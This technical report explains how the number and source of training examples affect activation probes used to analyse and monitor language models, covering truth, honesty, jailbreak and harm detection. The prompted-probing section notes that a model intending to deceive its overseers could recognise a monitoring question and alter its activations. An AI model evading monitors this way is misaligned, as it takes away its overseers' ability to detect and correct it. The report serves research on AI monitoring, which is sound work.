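# How the amount and source of training data affect probes of language model internals

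## What a probe is and where its training data comes from

A probe is a small model that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict a property of the text or of the model, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user's request is dangerous. The language model's own weights do not change during this training. A probe learns from examples that someone has to collect, write or generate, and both the number of examples and their source affect how well the probe works.

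In this report, "training data" means the data used to train the probe, not the data used to train the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, calls the probe's training data the "probing dataset" and the language model's the "original dataset".

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update r(x) from a token's vector x and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to x, giving x + r(x). This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, each activation has 3,584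 numbers and the stack has 28 layers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 280 activations, or about a million numbers.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studies how the LLaMA-2 models represent truth, using a set of true and false statements built for the purpose, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." The models process text from left to right, so their activations over "Baghdad" cannot reflect whether the sentence is true, because they have not yet processed "China". To find out which activations might, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt that placed Toronto in Canada and on the same prompt with "Toronto" replaced by "Chicago". They copied activations from the first run into the second, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Activations over the end of the statement and its full stop were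 among those with a large effect. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark chose the activations over the full stop at layer 15.

### How to make a probe

A probe's training data starts as texts. Marks and Tegmark took a list of world cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, dropped city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false statement about the country of each remaining city. They sampled the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. Without that step, sentences ending in "China" would have been mostly true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the word instead of truth.

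The researcher then runs each statement through the frozen model once and stores the activation at the full stop with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. Training the probe is then an ordinary classification problem with a few thousand numbers per example, and it no longer involves the language model.

Probes are usually trained with logistic regression. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability: p = σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for the true statements and low for the false ones, penalizing confident mistakes most heavily. Any probe that scores an activation by such a weighted sum is called a linear probe.

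The last step is to test the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, or on all of a different dataset to see whether the probe generalized. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) held out 36,000 test examples for each of their six tasks.

### The main types of probe

Logistic regression on the last token is the simplest design in common use. Another design takes even less computation because it needs no fitting procedure. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. A new statement with activations x gets the score θ·x, its position along the line from "average false" to "average true". Marks and Tegmark, who call this a mass-mean probe, argue that it can follow a concept more faithfully than logistic regression.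 If the activations also vary along another direction that overlaps with truth, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the overlap. This helps it classify the training data but moves its direction away from the direction of truth. On the larger models, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. Marks and Tegmark also added each probe's direction to the model's activations to make it treat false statements as true, and subtracted it for the reverse. The mass-mean direction had the stronger effect in seven of eight conditions.

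A long conversation has no single obvious token to read, as a statement about a city does, so the probe has to combine many tokens. It can average the token scores, (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ, where n is the number of tokens, or keep only the highest. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In its basic form it has two vectors, q and v. The value v·xⱼ scores token j for the concept, and the weight on that score is exp(q·xⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(q·xᵢ) over all tokens i. On our sentence, such a probe could learn to put nearly all its weight on the end and almost none on "The city of".

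The best probe design depends on the property being detected. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained several designs to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Attention probes and averaging probes did well, but the last-token probe did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation seldom show at a single point in it. Averaging works less well on long texts, where thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful passage.

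These probes all use a single layer. Wu and Wei also tested an all-layer probe, which Anthropic had developed for its safety classifiers. For each token, it joins the outputs of every layer into one vector and computes a weighted sum, which is the token's score. It then smooths the scores along the text and outputs the highest. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

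### Measuring how well a probe works

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose a probe gives three true statements about cities scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Wu and Wei use 1 minus AUROC, which they call probe error and which is about 0.11 in this example.

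AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. Acting on a probe's output also requires a threshold, which is usually set to give a fixed false-positive rate, the share of negative examples that the probe wrongly flags. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe flags at that threshold. For example, if a probe is tested on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, a false-positive rate of 1% means that it labels ten false statements as true. If it also labels 430 of the true statements as true, its recall is 43%.

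AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can disagree badly. Suppose a probe scores 100 true and 100 false statements, and two of the false ones score above everything else while the other 98 score below every true one. The AUROC is 0.98. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false positive, so the threshold has to be above at least one of the two outliers, and therefore above every true statement. Recall is zero. Real probes show milder versions of this. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that ranked one type of lie well above honest answers but flagged none of those lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. Even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms a day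 for a service with a million harmless conversations a day.

### Analysis and monitoring

Probes began as instruments for studying neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which can measure temperature in many places without disturbing it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. By then, language researchers were already training classifiers on word vectors to see what grammar and meaning the vectors contained. In this line of work, researchers want to learn what a model encodes and how easily a simple classifier can read it out. Belinkov stresses that a good score does not show whether the model uses the information, since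 the probe only finds a correlation.

More recently, probes have become runtime monitors (*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, 2026). They are attractive for this because the model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. That work informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini.

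Analysis and monitoring call for different data. For analysis, a narrow and tidy dataset helps because it leaves few explanations for a good score besides the property under study. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) compares the ideal probing dataset to the diagnostic suites of software engineers, which are collections of test cases that cover difficult edge cases. A monitor has to work on whatever users send, and held-out texts from the training source are a poor guide to that. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one probe for malicious requests on Google's Gemma-3-4b scored 99.6% on held-out texts from its own sources but 29.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore made each of their test sets differ from the training data in some way that matters in production, such as prompt length or number of turns.

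### Where the examples come from

The most obvious source is labelled human text. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on Enron-Spam, a collection of real e-mails that are already labelled. The city statements are similar, with words from a template and labels from a geographical database. For many concepts in AI safety, no such collection exists or it is too small, so researchers use generated prompts, which are texts that a language model writes to illustrate the concept. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write all their training examples. They also had it label the human-written conversations on which they tested the probe, so a text and its label can come from different sources.

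Probes can also be trained on prompts without labels. A researcher can pair "The city of Baghdad is in China" with "The city of Baghdad is not in China" without marking which is true. One of the two must be, and contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, looks for a direction along which the members of such pairs lie far apart. General text, such as web pages or everyday chats, is not chosen with the concept in mind, but it can give a probe examples of harmless traffic. Kramár and colleagues include user traffic, stripped of personal details, among the texts that their probe should not flag.

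Whatever its source, training text is on-policy if the probed model wrote it and off-policy otherwise. The e-mails of Tyagi and Heimersheim are off-policy, while their honesty probes train on answers that Llama-3.3-70B itself gave under pressure to be dishonest. Off-policy examples seem suitable for a property of the text, such as being spam. But to lie, a model must assert a falsehood while representing the correct answer. When a researcher feeds it "The city of Baghdad is in China", it only processes a falsehood, and its activations may well differ between the two cases. Al Zami and colleagues used both kinds of text. They tested on lies that the models had produced themselves, but built one of their detectors by inserting the same denial, "I do not know the answer", as the model's reply to questions that it could answer and questions that nobody could.

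"More data" can also mean several things. It can mean more examples, such as another thousand cities, which is what most learning curves show on the horizontal axis. The unit of counting matters here. Wu and Wei count single labelled rows, but their rows come in minimal pairs (two texts that differ only in the part that decides the label), so 1,000 labels are 500 pairs. "More data" can also mean more kinds, that is, more types of situation within one concept. For truth, these could be negated statements, Spanish translations or comparisons of numbers, all of which Marks and Tegmark have in their collection. Even a large dataset can contain few kinds. Wu and Wei's truth dataset has 1,151,844 rows but only 37 relations, such as birthplace or political party, each with a single sentence template.

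More training data can also mean more tokens. A conversation of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 activations at every layer but only one label, so it cannot replace 10,000 separately labelled texts. Kramár and colleagues found that adding long texts increased the compute needed for training more than tenfold for similar results, so they trained on short prompts and redesigned the probe to handle long ones.

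## Why a linear probe needs many examples, and what happens when one class is rare

A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights to set, often from a few hundred examples. It can always fit so few examples. The more of that fit is due to chance, the worse the probe performs on new texts, and the chance part shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows.

### Fitting any labels at all

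If three points on a plane are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the true points from the false ones for each of the eight ways to label them true or false. Four points have 16 labellings, of which a line can separate at most 14. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line works when one pair of opposite corners is true and the other pair is false. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line or four on a plane.

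When activations have d = 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, provided the activations are in general position. Suppose a researcher labels 300 statements about cities by coin toss and fits a probe with no limit on the size of its weights. The probe will fit all 300 labels but do no better than guessing on new statements. Perfect training accuracy on a few hundred examples therefore doesn't show whether the activations contain the property being probed.

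Beyond 4,097 examples, some labellings become impossible to fit, but most remain possible until the number of examples nears twice that. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover proved a theorem that gives the exact number of labellings a linear classifier can fit. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives from it that the largest number of randomly labelled points a linear classifier can separate is, on average, twice the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a constant b, a probe can almost certainly fit 7,800 randomly labelled examples. It can fit 8,194 about half the time, and 8,600 almost never.

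### Regularisation

When many directions separate the training examples, plain logistic regression has no best solution. If w and b separate the classes, doubling both makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction, however, approaches the one that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the classes, as Mor and Carmon (2025) explain in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*. With few examples, the position of that gap depends heavily on which texts happen to be in the training set.

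Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights. The Python library scikit-learn minimises ½‖w‖² + C × (total loss), so a small C means a strong penalty. Because the total loss grows with the number of examples and the penalty does not, the penalty matters most when data are scarce.

A very strong penalty keeps w so close to zero that the probe gives every example nearly the same probability. With balanced classes, each positive example then adds the same small multiple of its activation to w, and each negative example subtracts the same multiple of its own. As a result, w points from the average negative activation to the average positive one, the same direction as in a difference-of-means probe. Choosing between logistic regression and a difference of means is therefore partly a choice of C.

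Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*, worked out the best regularization penalty for separating two round clusters of points. According to *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023), they found that when the clusters are of equal size, the best penalty is infinitely strong, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions. Strong penalties also work well on real activations, although these do not form round clusters. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their probes on raw activations did best with C = 0.001, which makes the penalty 1,000 times stronger than scikit-learn's default.

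### Noise in the class means

For round clusters, we can calculate how many examples a difference-of-means probe needs. Suppose each activation is its class's centre plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the d coordinates, and the two centres are a distance Δ apart. A researcher who knew the centres could project each activation onto the line between them and classify it by which side of the midpoint it fell on. Each centre is Δ/2 from the midpoint, so the accuracy would be Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t standard deviations above its mean. For Δ = 4, this is about 98%. More data cannot improve on this accuracy, because the clusters overlap.

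In practice, the researcher has to estimate the centres, say from n/2 examples each. Each average then has a variance of 2/n in every coordinate, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/n. This is small for a single coordinate, but it adds up over d coordinates, so the squared length of the total error is about 4d/n. In high dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the true difference between the centres. By Pythagoras, the estimated difference therefore has a length of about √(Δ² + 4d/n).

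The probe multiplies a new activation by this estimated difference. Measured from the midpoint, which we take as known, a positive example scores Δ²/2 on average, because only the true part of the direction contributes. The scores spread around that average with a standard deviation equal to the length of the estimated difference. Dividing one by the other gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)) ).

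For d = 4,096 and Δ = 4, the calculation gives these values:

| Training examples | Angle between estimated and true direction | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80° | 100% | 64% | 0.689 |
| 320 | 61° | 100% | 84% | 0.916 |
| 3,200 | 29° | 99% | 96% | 0.993 |
| Unlimited | 0° | 98% | 98% | 0.998 |

The two accuracy columns differ because the estimated direction includes each training example's own noise. This shifts the example's score toward the correct class by about 2d/n. With 32 examples, the shift is 256 points, while the real difference between the classes contributes only 8.

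When n = 4d/Δ², which is 1,024 examples here, the error in the direction is as long as the true difference, and accuracy is about 92%. Doubling the number of dimensions would double the number of examples at which the two lengths are equal. Halving Δ would quadruple that number and also lower the maximum accuracy from 98% to 84%.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a more general version for tumour classification, where researchers may have thousands of gene measurements from a few dozen patients. Their theorem allows for correlated noise and unequal classes, and its bound reduces to the formula above when the classes are equal and round. They showed that noise in the estimated centres can make a classifier no better than guessing, even when the true centres would separate the classes perfectly. To reduce this noise,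 they test each coordinate separately for a difference between the classes and keep only the most informative ones, which lowers d.

### Why real probes often need fewer examples

Real probes often do far better than 64% with 32 examples, mainly because most of the variation in activations is along a few directions. The calculation assumed equal variation in all 4,096. Noise accumulates only along directions in which activations vary, so if the examples of a class spread out along 50 directions and hardly at all along the others, 50 replaces 4,096 in the formula, and 32 examples give an accuracy of about 96%. For points that lie in a subspace, Cover's theorem likewise depends on the dimension of the subspace, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes. With 50 dimensions, a probe is guaranteed to fit random labels for only 51 examples.

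This helps only if the few directions are not too noisy. An error along a direction unrelated to the concept, such as one that tracks a text's length or language, does more damage when activations vary much more along that direction than along the concept. Unlike a difference of means, logistic regression can correct for this, but only if the penalty is not too strong. This may be why the best penalty for real activations is finite.

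The classes may also be far apart. With Δ = 10, 32 examples are enough for 98% accuracy even in 4,096 dimensions with equal variance in every direction. A familiar concept such as spam could have classes this far apart.

Tillman and Mossing have some evidence that a few directions can be enough. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features from a dictionary of about 512,000. With their largest training set, a probe that read ten of these features detected harassment about as well as probes that read many more. However, they needed labelled examples to pick the ten, so the result shows that a few directions can capture the concept, but not how many directions the activations use in total.

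### When one class is rare

A monitor's developer typically has plenty of harmless conversations and very few examples of the behaviour to detect. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the noise term 4d/n in the formula becomes d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). With ten of each, the sum in brackets is 0.2. Adding negatives can bring it down to 0.1 but no further, so even unlimited negatives help no more than doubling both classes to 20. Most of the reduction comes from the first 90 added negatives, since ten positives with 100 negatives give about the same noise as 18 of each.

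Much the same is true of logistic regression with a fixed number of weights and a very large dataset. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the error in the weights shrinks with the number of rare cases, not the size of the whole dataset. A researcher can discard most of the common cases without losing precision, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the rare ones. Copying the rare cases to balance the classes adds no information, and Wang showed that it can even make the estimates less precise.

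Class imbalance also makes the threshold less accurate. Our calculation assumed that the midpoint between the class averages was known, but a researcher has to estimate it, and the average of ten positives is much noisier than the average of 1,750 negatives. With d = 4,096 and Δ = 4, this noise moves the threshold so far that the probe labels almost every new example as negative. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is still 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a probe trained on ten of each class. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) treats the threshold and the scoring direction as separate problems for this reason. A researcher can easily reset the threshold after training but needs better data to fix a bad direction.

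Overfitting also hurts the rare class more. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports a simulation with 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, where 15% of the examples were in the rare class and a linear classifier got every training example right. On new examples, each class's scores formed a bell curve, and the two curves overlapped. On the training examples, the scores that would have fallen short of the margin piled up at its edge instead. These made up more than half of the rare class's scores. The same shape appeared when the researchers trained a classifier on activations from BERT, an early language model, for 6,377 film reviews, about 2% of which were negative.

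A common remedy is to give each rare example more weight in the loss. Mor and Carmon explain that this does little for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, because the loss can approach zero whatever the weights are, and long training leads to the same direction. They get better results by moving the threshold after training, or by requiring a wider margin for the rare class. With only two classes, moving the threshold doesn't change AUROC. Reweighting can still make a difference when a penalty stops the probe from fitting perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim use such a penalty in their linear probes, and found that reweighting worked better than sampling the rare class more often.

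### Training with one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim asked whether a developer who had caught a model misbehaving only a few times could train a useful probe from those cases. They combined a small number of positives with either an equal number of negatives or every negative available. For the spam task, they probed Google's Gemma-2-9b and had 1,750 legitimate e-mails as negatives. For the honesty task, from the MASK benchmark, they probed Llama-3.3-70B and had 340 honest answers as negatives.

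Tyagi and Heimersheim tried 13 probe designs with ten random shuffles of the data. To keep factual mistakes out of the comparison, they used only examples that the model answered correctly. The test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives. They held back no examples for tuning, since a developer with three positives could not spare any. They also tested the spam probes on text messages, a type of spam that was not in the training data.

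The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five designs with the highest AUROC at one to ten positives. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron e-mails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
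| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

On the e-mails and the honesty task, the AUROC gains fit the formula if activations vary along few directions. With 50 directions, Δ = 2 and 340 negatives, the formula gives a gain of about 0.06 at five positives and 0.01 at 100. With 4,096 directions and Δ = 4, it gives about 0.04 at both, so the gain would not have disappeared by 100 positives. This is only a consistency check, because we chose 50 directions and Δ = 2 to match the results, and the best probes were not all differences of means. The formula also does not explain why recall on the honesty task improved more with 50 to 150 positives than with one to ten.

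The text-message results suggest that the source of the extra negatives matters, though Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive. All 1,750 extra negatives are e-mails from the Enron collection, so they give a very precise average of ordinary Enron mail, which differs from ordinary text messages. Adding more of these e-mails reduces random noise in the average but doesn't correct the mismatch. Attention probes were another exception, with a lower AUROC when trained on the many negatives and often high recall when trained on balanced data.

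### Positives written by a language model

If there are too few positive examples, a language model could write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam e-mails and asked for new ones in batches of five, telling it to do more than swap keywords. Each request included all the e-mails generated so far, and a script rejected any batch that contained an exact duplicate.

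Doubling the positives in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real e-mails. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling the positives worked best. Performance fell at ten and twenty times the original number, especially when GPT-4o-mini had very few real e-mails to start from. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class got much worse with many generated e-mails, while probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving.

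We can extend the calculation to see why a moderate amount might be best. Suppose there are k real positives, and generated ones bring the total to u × k. If the average generated e-mail is a distance B from the average real one, the squared error in the estimated centre of the positives is about

d/(uk) + (1 − 1/u)² B².

The first term is random noise, and the second is the bias from the generator's style. Doubling the positives (u = 2) halves the noise but adds a quarter of B². At u = 20, little noise remains, but the bias term has reached 90% of B². *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024), a theoretical study of using language models to write examples for rare classes, likewise finds a bias that more real data does not reduce.

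Tyagi and Heimersheim found that generated examples helped least when real ones were scarcest. If B were fixed, they should have helped most in that case, because the noise is largest there. B probably grows when the generator has only one or two e-mails to imitate. When Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated spam, they found that some of it was highly similar, even though the script had removed exact copies.

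Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) argue in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* that synthetic examples of a rare class are redundant where the classes are well separated, and that where the classes overlap, some are invalid because they really belong to the other class. The usual quality check, which compares synthetic examples with the data that produced them, underestimated the share of invalid examples in 96–99% of the conditions they tested.

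GPT-4o-mini was presumably trained on far more spam than the ten e-mails in its prompt, so it can add something new. It may not have that advantage for a new kind of misbehaviour in an advanced AI system. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if only the misbehaving system could write further examples, developers could not easily check their quality or variety.

### Asking a question before probing

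More examples reduce the noise in a probe's direction. A developer can also try to strengthen the signal so that fewer examples are enough. Tillman and Mossing did this with a method they call prompted probing. They added a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and read the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer.

They compared it with an ordinary last-token probe and a probe on sparse autoencoder features, varying the number of training examples but always keeping half positive and half negative. The tasks were to detect wrong answers by GPT-4o to factual questions, positive film reviews, and harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts. A fourth method, which needed no training, was to ask the model the question and compare the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No".

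Prompted probing was the most data-efficient method overall. Its lead over the ordinary probe was widest with few examples, and the sparse autoencoder probe roughly caught up with it when there were many. The model's own yes-or-no answer was hard to beat with little training data, but every kind of probe could outperform it with enough data, most clearly on the factual questions. Putting the labelled examples in the prompt instead of training a probe on them did not help, and on harassment and violence, adding more examples tended to make the answers worse.

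Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model collect relevant information from the whole passage at the last token. That would mean a larger Δ in the formula. The advantage also carried over to other kinds of text. In four tests, such as training on English passages and testing on other languages, the prompted probe did at least as well as the ordinary one, while the sparse autoencoder probe did worse in two. But the harassment test set has only 149 positive passages, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

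Prompted probing takes more compute than ordinary probing because the model has to process the conversation a second time with the question attached. Placing the question only at the end reduces this compute, because the model can process the conversation once and then process only a short question for each category, such as harassment or violence. This worked almost as well as also putting the instruction at the start.

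The question also creates a security risk. A model that intended to deceive its overseers could recognise it as a sign of monitoring and change its activations in response. An ordinary probe gives the model no such cue, so Tillman and Mossing think this kind of probe may be safer in that situation, even though it needs more examples.

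## Measured learning curves, from 32 labels to a million

The two-cluster calculation predicts a learning curve only for idealised data. Wu and Wei measured the curves of real probes, using ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labelled examples. Earlier studies had varied some of the conditions that affect a probe's performance, but none had jointly varied the number of labels, the size and family of the language model, the task and the type of probe.

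### Why public datasets were unsuitable

Wu and Wei first ran probes on 26 public safety datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B (7B means 7 billion parameters). They examined 14 of the datasets more closely. On seven of these, the all-layer probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels, which left little room to measure improvement. On other datasets, the probe was still improving when the labels ran out. None of the 14 was large enough for a training set of 100,000 examples.

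To find out why the tasks were so easy, Wu and Wei trained a bag-of-words classifier on each of the 14. This kind of classifier uses only the words and two-word phrases in a text, without a language model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across the tasks. If most harmful requests in a dataset contain words like "hack" and the harmless ones do not, a probe can score well by detecting those words, and its learning curve then shows how many examples it takes to learn them.

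### Six tasks built from minimal pairs

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs. The truth dataset pairs the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the United States Marine Corps. Every false ending is the true ending for someone else, so the phrase "Marine Corps" does not mark a statement as false. The sycophancy dataset turns these facts into conversations in which a user makes either the true or the false claim and the assistant agrees in the same words either way. The probe has to detect when the assistant is agreeing with a false claim.

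In the policy-violation dataset, both examples in a pair show the same content, usually a request with a chatbot's response, next to two different policy clauses, and the content breaks only one of them. For the general-harm dataset, Anthropic's Claude rewrote harmful requests from public collections and wrote a harmless version of each. One request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version asks about "stage money" notes. The other two datasets largely reuse these requests. The jailbreak dataset puts both requests in a pair inside the same text designed to make a model comply, such as a role-play persona, or encodes both in the same way. The prompt-injection dataset hides both in an e-mail, a web page or other data that an AI agent reads.

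Length, topic and tone are nearly the same within a pair, so they are of little use to a probe. Some cues are harder to remove. While Claude was writing the general-harm pairs, a program counted words that kept appearing on only one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even so, 13,896 more pairs had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless twin. Later edits reduced this difference to 7,377, out of about 523,000 pairs. In the truth dataset, a reader can guess from the spelling alone that Genichi Kawakami's given name is Gen'ichi rather than Angelo. A classifier that used such spelling cues reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names.

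Minimal pairs also narrow what a classifier learns. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied pairs in which people had edited a sentence to change whether it follows from another. If every edit swaps "eating" for "drinking", a classifier learns to rely on the verb. It may miss a change from "two children" to "three children", because number words never differed within a pair. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that unedited features look irrelevant, and that training on such pairs can be worse than training on ordinary examples. They also fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on pairs whose edits only inserted words. Its accuracy was 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits to negations, compared with 69% on the same negation edits after training on ordinary examples.

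The false statements in Wu and Wei's truth dataset differ from true ones only in their endings. The truth curves therefore measure how well a probe learns to recognise a wrong ending in a short factual statement, and give little evidence about how well it handles negations or comparisons of numbers.

### Why AUROC hides steady progress

Wu and Wei trained their probes on 20 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Seven of these are Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With a million labels on the truth task, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.944 on the largest.

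Probe error (1 minus AUROC) falls from 0.18 to 0.056 in these results, following a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by about 0.86, which eliminates about one in seven of the remaining cases in which the probe ranks a negative example above a positive one. AUROC seems to level off as it approaches 1 because there is less error left to remove. A doubling adds about 0.025 to AUROC at the small end, but only about 0.010 between 36 and 72 billion parameters.

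The choice of metric can also create the opposite illusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on language model internals, says that giving credit only for exactly correct answers can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, and that this explains some reported jumps but not all.

### Error and model size

The straight line is a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, and E(N) is the error with a million labels, which Wu and Wei treat as the lowest error a probe on that model can reach. A is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls as model size increases. For the all-layer probe on the truth task with Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. All seven models are within 0.012 of the line.

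### Error and the number of labels

With 32 labels, most of the all-layer probes did little better than guessing. As labels were added, the error fell and then levelled off near E(N), sooner on larger models. Wu and Wei describe this with a second formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels. The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, so labels can reduce it by at most 0.5 − E(N). The fraction at the end is the share of that reduction still to come. It is 1 when there are no labels and one half when D = B/√N, the half-gain size. Wu and Wei fit the constant B to the data, and it is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the truth task.

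Take a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the actual size of Qwen2.5-7B. Its floor is 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22), or 0.096, and its half-gain size is 3,400/√7.6, or about 1,230 labels. The formula then gives:

| Labels | Share of improvement still to come | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97% | 0.490 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.319 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0.140 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.097 |

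Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels lowers the error by 0.04. The next 900,000 labels lower it by less than 0.005. More labels cannot bring it below 0.096, because E(N) does not depend on D. To reach 0.05, the developer would need a larger model, with about 150 billion parameters if the power law continues that far.

The real model learned more slowly than the formula predicts. It needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and 16,000 to reach 0.15, roughly twice the formula's 3,600 and 8,000. It did not reach 0.10 even with a million labels. The formula uses one value of B for all seven models. When Wu and Wei fitted a separate half-gain size to this model, they got 2,132.

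In the separate fits, the half-gain size falls from 8,177 labels on the 0.5B model to 243 on the 72B model. It does not fall at every step (it is 975 on the 3B model), but the overall trend is close to 1/√N, so a model four times as large needs about half as many labels to get halfway to its floor.

This happens even though the all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest model and 655,360 on the largest, and more dimensions required more examples in the two-cluster calculation. The calculation also showed that fewer examples are enough when the classes lie further apart or when activations vary along few directions. At least one of these conditions must become more favorable as models grow, by enough to outweigh the extra weights.

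### What sets the floor

A floor could arise because a linear probe misses information that a more flexible one could find. Wu and Wei tested this on the truth task by replacing the last-token probe with a small neural network on the same layer. With a million labels, this lowered AUROC slightly, by an average of at most 0.004 across 13 models. The more flexible probe therefore did no better, at least at that layer and token.

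The language model's own training greatly affects probe error. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in its training. With a million labels, probe error was 0.286 on the version saved after 10,000 steps and 0.111 on the finished base model. Both versions have the same number of parameters.

Much of the floor for truth probably comes from facts the model never learned. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure people and places, and a model that never learned which branch of the military someone served in cannot represent whether a statement about it is true. The sycophancy results fit this explanation. For that dataset, Wu and Wei kept only facts that a small Qwen2.5 assistant had judged correctly in both the true and the false version, and the floor on the 7B model is about half as high as for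 truth. However, the filter is not very strict, because an assistant answering at random would judge both versions correctly for a quarter of the facts.

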